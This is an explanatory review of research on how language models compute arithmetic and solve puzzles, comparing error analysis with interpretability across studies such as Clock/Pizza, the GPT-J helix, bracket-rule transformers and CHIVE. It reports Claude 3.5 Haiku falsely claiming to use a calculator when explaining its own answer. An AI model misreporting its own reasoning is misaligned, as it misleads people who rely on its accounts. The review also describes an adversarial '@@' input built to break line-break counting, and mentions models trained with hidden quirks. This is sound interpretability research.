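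River Crossing is better evidence of a missing procedure. With three pairs and a boat for two, the solution takes only 11 moves, so output limits and slowly accumulating errors are unlikely explanations for failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves, although it could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that its training included few examples of River Crossing. Not all reasoning models fail this way, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable puzzles that use a boat for two.

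Newer models can also get much further on long tasks, as GPT-5.4 did on Jiang and Zhai's puzzles about a line of people when it reasoned at length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out that the length of task models can complete may grow greatly even when their progress on short tasks seems to be slowing. If a model's accuracy on each move rose from 99% to 99.9%, for instance, its success with eight disks would rise from 8% to 77%. A newer model that solves a puzzle where older ones collapsed may therefore be using the same method with fewer mistakes.

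## Do failure patterns and interpretability agree about arithmetic?

Researchers have studied how models do arithmetic both by analyzing wrong answers and by examining the model's internal computations, sometimes in the same model. If both methods are sound, they should lead to the same mechanism.

### Two algorithms with the same answers

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 numbers. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. After training on 30% of them, the network eventually got nearly all the others right, so someone who could see only its answers would have almost no errors to study.

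Inside, the network places the numbers around several circles and adds their angles. It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly a weighted sum of terms like this, one for each circle:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k sets how far apart neighboring numbers are on that circle. The cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer.

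For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, which is 150 minus 113. On the circle with k = 14, 37 gets a score of 1, but 45 gets 0.998, because it is eight steps past 37 and eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost one full turn. The network separates the two answers by using five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with k = 35, 45 gets −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

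This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues ablated the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Ablating all the other frequencies slightly improved performance.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a similar network can reach perfect accuracy with what they call the Pizza algorithm, instead of adding angles, which they call the Clock algorithm. A Pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints for 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 both lie towards 3. The midpoint for 8 + 10, which also equals 6 on the clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs that add up to 6 have their midpoints on one line through the center, so the network can work out the answer from that line.

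This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, like 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the center, which is on every line. The lines are also hard to tell apart near the center. A Pizza network's score for an answer is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b) / p)|, where p is the number of positions on the clock. The table shows the score of the right answer, 6, on a single circle with p = 12 and k = 1.

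| Sum | Difference between the numbers | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 + 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues' networks added on a clock with 59 numbers and used several circles, so a pair that was nearly opposite on one circle could be close together on another. Both kinds of network got every sum right, so their answers have a likelihood ratio of 1, however many sums a researcher tests. The scores they give the right answers can still distinguish them. The researchers measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to how much it varies among all pairs. The result was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network, where the difference largely determines the score, and 0.85 for a typical Clock network.

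The researchers also made the hidden weakness produce errors by leaving a Pizza network only one circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between the numbers, as the formula predicts. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4% right, while a Clock network got everything right.

Training also produced outcomes other than Clock and Pizza. Only about a third of the one-layer networks in the study arranged the numbers in circles, and deeper networks did so even less often. Some networks may also mix the Clock and Pizza algorithms. The number of algorithms depends partly on the level of description, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different networks share a single, more abstract algorithm.

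Researchers can also miss a simple method when they look inside a network. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), modular multiplication seemed to need a complicated algorithm only because researchers looked for circles with the numbers in their usual order. If we write each number as a power of the same base, we can multiply them by adding the exponents. On a clock with seven numbers, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers arranged by exponent, the network's method looks much like the Clock algorithm.

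### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, which makes them less likely to learn a single tidy method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examines individual neurons, the units of a transformer's feed-forward step, in four of these models. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

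Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Suppose a second neuron favors answers ending in 8 and a third favors answers between 140 and 160. Only 158, the right answer, gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics and conclude that the models combine many small memorized rules rather than using a robust algorithm or memorized sums.

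To test this, they ablated all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the heuristic applies, and by less on other problems. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute in the way their patterns suggest. But the researchers chose the types of heuristic by looking at those patterns, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

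Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to a single algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they studied on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. These models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spring. The models seem to add by running a form of the Clock algorithm on every circle at once.

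For 36 + 59, the circle of 10 adds 6 and 9 to get 5, the last digit of the answer. The circle of 5 adds 1 and 4 to get 0, and the circle of 2 shows that the answer is odd. The circle of 100 gives 95, and the line distinguishes 95 from 195.

In GPT-J, feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 mainly build the helix position of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the helix by patching in states computed from their formula. At best, this raised the right answer's score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the model's own state and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. But they could not isolate the step that combines the positions of the two numbers, so an important part of the algorithm is still a hypothesis.

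Circles of this kind may also help with problems that aren't written as sums. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a language model that appears to use circles of 2, 5 and 10 when working out a month. To support this, the researchers changed the model's position on all the circles at once, but they made the circles many times larger than normal. This is better evidence that the model can use the circles than that it normally does.

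In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the company studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. A review with the same title describes part of the second path as a lookup table that favors answers ending in 5 when the inputs end in 6 and 9.

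When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had probably learned that explanation from human-written text. Its explanation did match its internal computation when it found the square root of 0.64. But when asked for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. A model's account of its own method is therefore a poor substitute for studying its errors or internals.

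### Do these accounts conflict?

The disagreement about heuristics can't come only from studying different models, because Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of it seems to come from describing the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that favors answers ending in 5 is a heuristic when viewed alone, but it may also be part of the Clock algorithm if it gets its information from the circle of 10. Similarly, a neuron that favors answers between 150 and 180 may use the line.

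A substantive question remains about whether the neurons support an answer independently or rely on a shared representation of the sum. The evidence for a shared representation is good in GPT-J but weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses other algorithms as well, perhaps because its feed-forward steps have a different design. Nikankin and colleagues focused on a closely related Llama model, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models.

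The tasks differ too, as Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic operations. The helix explains addition and subtraction much better than some other tasks. For whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the model's state with the same number of dimensions. This supports Nikankin and colleagues' view that the circles are only part of how models do arithmetic.

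The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found fit either description. The last-digit path has the same function as the circle of 10, and the rough-size path has the same function as the line and the circle of 100.

All three accounts describe models that receive small numbers as single tokens. Gemma 2 9B receives each digit separately, so it must also have some way to combine them. Even GPT-J represents numbers of 100 or more differently from smaller ones. We should therefore be wary of using a mechanism found on two-digit sums to explain failures on twenty-digit ones.

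### GPT-J's errors of ten

GPT-J got 19.5% of the two-digit sums wrong. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If a child gave an answer that was 10 too low, such as 85 for 36 + 59, a teacher would suspect a forgotten carry.

If GPT-J failed to carry, its answers should be 10 too low mainly when the units digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were no more common among these errors than among its other errors. A missed carry would also never make an answer 10 too high.

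The circles explain this better. A number that is off by 10 has the right position on the circles of 2, 5 and 10, and is only a tenth of a turn away on the circle of 100. If the four circles count equally, the right answer scores 4, an answer off by 10 scores 3.81, and one off by 1 scores 1.12. GPT-J's actual scores tend to rise and fall every ten numbers. They also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why more of its answers are too low than too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model probably goes wrong when it converts the position of the sum into an answer.

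However, these errors don't distinguish the circles from the other two accounts. In a model with two paths, suppose the last-digit path gives 5 and the other path puts the answer between 88 and 97, so the answer is 95. If the rough estimate shifts to between 82 and 91, the answer becomes 85. A bag of heuristics would make the same mistake if the neurons for the last digit worked and those for the range did not. All three accounts predict errors of ten, so the likelihood ratios between them are probably close to 1.

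Nikankin and colleagues also examined why the mechanism they described fails on some problems, comparing 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. The failed problems had slightly more heuristics on average, though the researchers had thought there might be too few. The heuristics' total support for the right answer was a little lower in the failures. This result locates the weakness but doesn't predict which wrong number the model will give.

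The circles also suit base 10 specifically. In base 9, last digits repeat every nine numbers, so a model that relied on these circles would need another method. This is consistent with GPT-4's low accuracy in base 9, but these researchers didn't examine GPT-4.

### Why small transformers fail to learn multiplication

Models' trouble with long multiplication has several possible causes. Dziri and colleagues took it as a sign that models match familiar calculations. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers and compared a model that failed with one that succeeded. The model that failed, which had standard training, got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the whole answers.

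We can infer from those two figures that the errors are concentrated on particular digits. If every digit had an independent 81% chance of being right, about 19% of the eight-digit answers would be right. The model learned the first digit and the last three, but not the middle four.

The middle digits depend on more of the input. When we multiply 12 by 34, the units digit is 2 × 4 = 8. For the tens, we add 1 × 4 and 2 × 3 to get 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. For the hundreds, we add the carry to 1 × 3 and get 4, so the answer is 408. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the units digit depends on one pair of digits, while the fourth digit from the right depends on ten pairs, some only through carries.

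The successful model had the same design, but its training examples at first included written steps, which the researchers gradually removed until only the problem and the answer remained. After training, it got every test problem right without writing any steps. Its first layer collects pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieves the products needed.

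The researchers compared the two models by changing one input digit at a time and measuring the effect on each digit of the answer. The middle digits depended on the right inputs in the successful model, but some of these dependencies were missing in the failing one. A probe could also read the running total for each column (8, 10 and 4 in the small example) much more accurately in the successful model. The probe result is weaker evidence about the cause, because a model with accurate running totals would have little trouble with the digits.

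The best evidence comes from a change to the training. The researchers penalized a two-layer model for failing to represent the running totals, without showing it any written steps, and it then got 99% of answers right. The original failure was therefore not due to a lack of capacity. But the penalty also supplied information about which intermediate results to compute, so this result doesn't prove that the missing connections were the only obstacle.

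Bai and colleagues found that increasing the model from 2 layers to 12 didn't help. But they also mention an earlier 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after standard training, so their explanation may apply mainly to small models trained from scratch.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that distant digits need to interact only because we write numbers in a row. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighboring values, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is consistent with the missing connections that Bai and colleagues found, but it means the notation is part of the cause.

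### One failed test, several causes

A single score can also hide several faults, each of which matters only after researchers fix the one before it. Shintani (*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, 2026) trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and asked why it failed at three-digit addition. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution.) Training had covered every pair of digits, with and without a carry, so missing rules for adding digits could not explain the failure.

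Much of the failure came from the layout. The model got 92.0% of sums right when they looked like 49+07=056, but only 0.08% when extra zeros turned them into 049+007=0056. The numbers were the same, so we can't tell from this failure whether the model could add larger ones. When Shintani included the longer layout in training, accuracy on it rose to 44.3%.

The model still failed on real three-digit sums, now because of the hundreds digit. In sums of two-digit numbers, that digit is just the carry from the tens, 1 if there is one and 0 otherwise. The model seemed to have learned this as a rule, so for 241 + 320 it would favor the carry digit, 0, over the true digit, 5. On one set of tests, Shintani found that the model scored the carry digit 288 points above the true digit. After extra training on examples chosen to correct this, it scored the true digit 110 points higher. After the same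 amount of extra training on familiar sums, it still favored the carry digit.

Correcting the hundreds digit barely improved the model's accuracy on whole answers. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the top two digits were now right 68.9% of the time, but both lower digits were also right in only 4.8% of those cases. The model needed training to produce the right lower digits after the right upper ones. With that training, accuracy on these sums reached 54.1%, compared with 31.0% after an equal amount of other training.

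When a larger version of the model got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, the error was nearly always in the tens digit alone. That digit tended to be too low when there was no carry into the hundreds and too high when there was one. Training aimed at this pattern raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66.4% to 82.2%.

The evidence about the hundreds digit is the most convincing, because the proposed mechanism predicts a particular wrong digit and there is an obvious reason for the model to learn it. The order of the other faults partly reflects the order in which Shintani repaired them. Each repair also changed the model, so faults found later may not have existed in the original. Shintani used answers, scores and attention summaries but did not identify a circuit, so interpretability has not yet confirmed these mechanisms.

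### Where the two methods agreed

| Case | What the answers suggested | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Nothing, since both kinds of network were always right | Scores and internals separate Clock from Pizza |
| GPT-J's errors of ten | Forgotten carries | Trouble turning the sum's position into an answer |
| Claude's account of 36 + 59 | Carrying the 1 | Parallel paths for rough size and last digit |
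| Four-digit multiplication | No complete method for the middle digits | Missing connections, which different training can supply |
| Three-digit addition | A hundreds digit that only marks a carry | Scores and targeted training agree, but the circuit is unknown |

Behavior pointed to the right mechanism in multiplication, at least roughly, and probably in three-digit addition. In both cases, looking at each digit separately was much more informative than looking at the overall score. But the per-digit results alone couldn't show that a small transformer could learn multiplication, which became clear only after a change in its training.

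Researchers could tell whether a model used Clock or Pizza from its scores, but not from any set of its answers. They knew what to look for in the scores only because they had already worked out the two algorithms.

The clearest disagreements came from expecting a model to add as people do. Forgotten carries were a natural guess for the cause of GPT-J's errors, and Claude's explanation of its own answer also described carrying. But GPT-J's errors did not conflict with its internals. A closer look at which sums it got wrong was enough to reject forgotten carries, even without examining those internals.

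## Can a look inside predict where a model will fail?

In most of the arithmetic studies, researchers already knew which problems a model got wrong when they looked inside it. A harder test is to look inside first and then predict which new inputs will cause errors. Programs extracted from small transformers come closest to making this possible, because anyone can run them on a new input and see the output. Nobody has extracted a complete program from a large language model, so researchers have tried more limited kinds of prediction.

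We should also compare any such prediction with one made without looking inside the model. Someone who knows how the model was trained, or who has only read its answer, may predict its failures just as well with much less work.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

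| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | yes |
| `())((` | reject | reject | yes |
| `())(` | accept | reject | no |

All the models got at least 99% of familiar strings right, which they could do with either rule. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that are valid under the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Sixty-six models accepted every string, consistent with the counting rule. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, close to the complete rejection the nesting rule requires. The others fell in between.

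To predict these results from familiar strings alone, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end of the string, where the model gives its verdict. They called a bracket a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones at that point. In `())((`, only the third bracket is a violation. Some attention heads gave every violation more attention than every non-violation, or gave every violation less. The counting rule needs only the totals, so a head that makes this distinction suggests the model follows the nesting rule.

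The researchers looked for heads that did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings containing both kinds of bracket. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the test strings. But about a third of the models that rejected most of them had no such head. A transformer can check nesting with nearly even attention, so some models may follow the rule without showing this pattern.

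Li and colleagues also compared this method with others on models they had set aside. They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the prediction uses | New models, settings seen before | New models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that distinguish violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
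| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings are the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of weight decay (the penalty on large weights). If a researcher has already tested many models with the same settings, the settings alone predict failures better than the internals do. One reason is that no one-layer model learned the nesting rule. For models with new settings, however, the settings are almost useless and the internals still help. A new commercial model is probably closer to this case, because there aren't 150 similar models whose behavior is already known.

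In a second experiment, 79 larger transformers turned statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead would write "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules worked in training, where the first auxiliary was always the main one. Of the models with a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary, 76% followed the correct rule on new sentences. The study's figures imply that about two-thirds of all 79 models did, so knowing about the head improves predictions only modestly.

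### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To test whether the heads that predict the nesting rule help carry it out, Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that always attend most to violations became worse at rejecting the test strings. Other models have heads that attend to violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and to the remaining brackets otherwise. These models became better at rejecting the test strings, so their attention patterns had been making them less likely to follow the nesting rule.

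The second type was much more common. Among models with heads that distinguish violations, 81% had only this type. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result, with smaller effects. The researchers suggest that these heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

A sign can help predict where a model will fail without being part of the mechanism. A fever, for example, is a good sign of infection even though it helps the body fight the infection. But such a sign is reliable only in models similar to those where researchers found it, because it may not accompany the mechanism in other models.

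The ablations also had very different effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, and the size of the drop poorly predicted how much a model's behavior changed on the test strings. A researcher who ablated a head and tested the model only on familiar inputs could wrongly conclude that the head didn't matter. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads had almost no effect on either kind of input.

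### A shortcut used only on unfamiliar strings

Eighteen of the one-layer models followed a third rule on the test strings. They accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the roughly 55% that began with a closing one.

The models can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings. Half of the familiar strings were acceptable, and these all began with an opening bracket, but so did about half of the unacceptable ones. The shortcut would have been right only about 75% of the time, whereas the models were right at least 99% of the time. They must have had another procedure that worked on familiar strings but was overridden by the shortcut on unfamiliar ones.

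Someone who saw only the errors could easily conclude that these models judge strings by the first bracket. That rule correctly describes what they do on the test strings, but it isn't how they succeed on familiar ones. A teacher could make the same mistake after seeing only the errors of children who improvised when they couldn't borrow from a zero.

Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training. On this view, the model first learns to look at the first bracket, then learns something better and suppresses the shortcut, but only on the kinds of strings it sees in training. Many other one-layer models seemed to pass through a stage with the same error rate before they ended up counting. All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay ended up counting, which also fits this explanation because weight decay tends to remove circuits a model no longer needs. But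 the researchers didn't identify the circuit, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

A researcher can catch this mistake by working out how well the mechanism inferred from a model's errors would do on familiar inputs before using it to explain the model's successes. Here it would score 75%, which is far too low to explain them. The check wouldn't help with a shortcut that gives the right answer on nearly all familiar inputs.

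Inspecting the attention heads would not have helped much in predicting the shortcut either. None of the one-layer models had heads that distinguish violations. This correctly suggests that these models don't follow the nesting rule, but it doesn't separate the 18 from the models that count. The training settings are more informative, because all 18 were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay.

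### Checking whether an answer came from the usual mechanism

Li and colleagues predicted how a model would treat a whole class of inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer to a single input is correct. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B on five tasks: working out who receives something in a sentence about two people (IOI), checking whether a price is within a range (PriceTag), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and following instructions (UnlearnHP).

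Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a mechanism researchers have already found. A PriceTag question, for example, might ask whether a $6 item costs between $4 and $9. The model checks the price against each limit, and the researchers can find where it stores each result.

Now suppose the prices are in lira and the item costs 12. The model should have stored that the price is not below the upper limit. The researchers patch this stored state into several dollar problems that the model correctly answers "yes". If the answers change to "no", the model probably handled the lira problem in the usual way, and its answer is likely to be right. If the patch has no consistent effect, the model must have reached its answer in some other way, so there is less reason to trust that answer.

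Value probing, the other new method, takes less compute. The researchers train a small classifier to read the stored result, such as "below the limit" or "not below the limit", from the model's internal state, and use its confidence to predict whether the model will answer correctly. A state that doesn't clearly belong to either group suggests that the answer will be wrong.

The table compares these methods with two older ones: the model's confidence in its answer and a probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The scores are AUROCs, this time for ranking right answers above wrong ones. Each cell gives the score for familiar inputs first, then the score for changed ones.

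| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe for right answers | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| IOI, different language | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |

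The probe for right answers was the best of the four methods on familiar PriceTag questions, but it did little better than chance when the currency changed. It had probably learned a kind of shortcut, relying on a feature that accompanies errors only in the familiar questions. Counterfactual simulation's score fell much less. It scored highest on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tested, and on average it improved the AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller and less consistent on familiar inputs.

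The method works best when researchers know the mechanism well. MMLU questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, but Huang and colleagues could use only the mechanism for choosing among lettered options. With distracting text, counterfactual simulation beat the model's confidence in its answer by just 0.04. On longer inputs in the instruction task, the model's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.931 compared with 0.860.

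Counterfactual simulation also can't show in advance which kinds of input will make a model fail, since researchers have to run the model on each new input. It can warn them when the model stops working in its usual way, which could be very useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

### Designing an input to fool the model

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a mechanism they had found to design a new input that would cause an error. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. If the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, adding a space and "tin" brings the total to 46, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so "aluminum" has to go on the next line. Like counting the letters in "strawberry", this is difficult because the model receives tokens, not characters.

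Several attention heads together estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Others compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, and later parts of the model compare that room with the length of the next word. When the researchers replaced the model's internal character count with a different one, its line-break decisions changed accordingly.

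Gurnee and colleagues then examined the counting heads in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, heads that normally look back to the previous line break sometimes look back to the symbols "@@" instead. This makes sense because the relevant text in those records may start after the symbols, but it suggested that "@@" would disrupt the count in ordinary prose.

The researchers inserted "@@" into a passage where the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79 just before the word "aluminum". The insertion did not make the line longer, but the model stopped predicting the break correctly, and the counting heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break. The researchers also tried 180 two-character strings. With most of them, a line break remained the model's top prediction. The few that caused serious disruption were mostly symbols used in code, and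 strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to cause more disruption.

The same trick worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. The model tended to choose the line containing "@@", unless the text after the symbols was longer than the other line. We would expect this if the model starts counting at "@@", and it is better evidence for the mechanism than disruption alone.

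Studying the internals led to a failure that ordinary tests would probably have missed, since few people would think of testing line breaks by adding "@@" to a sentence about metals. But several of the 180 strings also caused serious disruption, so someone could have found such failures by trying strings at random. Knowing the mechanism let the researchers say which string to try and why it should work.

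### When the transcript is just as useful

In these three studies, researchers knew which task they were investigating and chose what to look for inside the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether general-purpose interpretability tools help predict how a change to the prompt would affect odd behavior that turned up in ordinary conversations.

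In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a function called randomNum, which has two inputs named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max" and then adds "min", so a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2 give a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, for example as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names evidently caused most of the errors.

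The researchers built a system called CHIVE to find thousands of cases like this automatically. One language model looks for unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs. For Gemma, this produced 1,294 claims that a certain edit would change a certain behavior. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the frequency by 15 points or less. They left out cases in between.

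Another language model, the predictor, then read the transcript and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools for reading Gemma's internal states. An activation oracle answers questions about those states, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into separate features with short labels. The table shows the AUROC for three predictors.

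| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when Claude could use them more often.

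Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the natural-language autoencoder's output. It usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but the predictor could already see both in the transcript. It described the first as causing the second for only 3 of the 479 true claims they examined. The tool also made Claude more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly canceled out.

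Some of the descriptions were misleading. In one case, a user asked about the goals of Twitch streamers. The user didn't name a channel, but Gemma looked up one called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had predicted correctly.

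These results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read internal states but not change them, because changing them comes close to running the experiment whose result it has to predict. This ruled out counterfactual simulation, which depends on patching. Counterfactual simulation also uses a mechanism that researchers have worked out for one task, while the tools in this study had to work for any behavior.

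The tools had helped in earlier studies in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked others to find it. Such a quirk often shows up inside the model as a concept unrelated to the prompt, like a secret word. But the cause of an everyday error is usually already in the prompt, and the hard part is seeing which of the prompt's many features matters.

Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behavior. Given only a description of the behavior, two earlier versions of Claude named the same cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts in every case. The tools may still be better at suggesting explanations than at testing them, but in these cases language models could usually suggest the same explanation without them.

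A model might also have special access to its own internal states. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behavior and each other's. Llama predicted Qwen's behavior about as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's about as well as Llama did, so there was no sign of special access.

Anthropic uses similar tools in its safety reports, often to say what a model believed or intended. In a summary of the study for the company, Karvonen and colleagues point out that such statements often imply a prediction. For example, a model's belief that it had permission to do something is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have done it without that belief. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive evidence until the tools do better on tests like this one. They also note that most of the behavior they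 studied was fairly simple, so the tools might do better on more sophisticated behavior, such as deceiving a grader.

### A high score without the intended method

A look inside a model can also be less informative than a well-chosen ordinary test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) argue that test scores can't reliably distinguish real generalization from shortcuts. They trained two identical small models to turn requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the model should query the "website" column of the "backup" table. To find the right names reliably, it has to read the schema, the description of the database.

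One model saw the schema during training and the other didn't. On new requests, the first model, given the schema, got 99.1% of the table and column names right. The second, without the schema, still got 93.5%, presumably because it had learned which names usually go with which words. By these scores, the models look almost equally good.

Habibi and colleagues then checked the internals of both models on 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. A model passed if the word affected which answer it preferred, patching one layer restored at least 90% of the difference, and the same layer worked across many examples. The model trained with the schema passed in 76% of cases and the other in 59%.

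The model trained without the schema had a high score but often broke these rules. However, the internal check separated the two models less clearly than ordinary tests did. The model trained with the schema got 94.0% of its queries completely correct and the other got 72.1%, a gap of 22 points compared with 17 for the internal check. When the researchers gave the second model the schema too, only 10.4% of its queries were completely correct, a clear sign that it had never learned to use one.

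The 59% is also hard to explain if passing means a model has a circuit for reading the schema, because this model had never seen a schema in training. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds need calibrating on models whose mechanisms are known, and that patching can restore an answer by an unintended route. More than one explanation can fit the same internal evidence, so passing such a check doesn't establish that a model uses the intended method.

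### A competition to predict failures

A larger test is under way. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) describe a competition based on mathematical olympiad problems. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will also solve changed versions of it. For many problems, mathematicians have written a short program that computes the answer for different numbers, so the organizers can produce as many versions as they need. At least half of the problems have never appeared on the internet.

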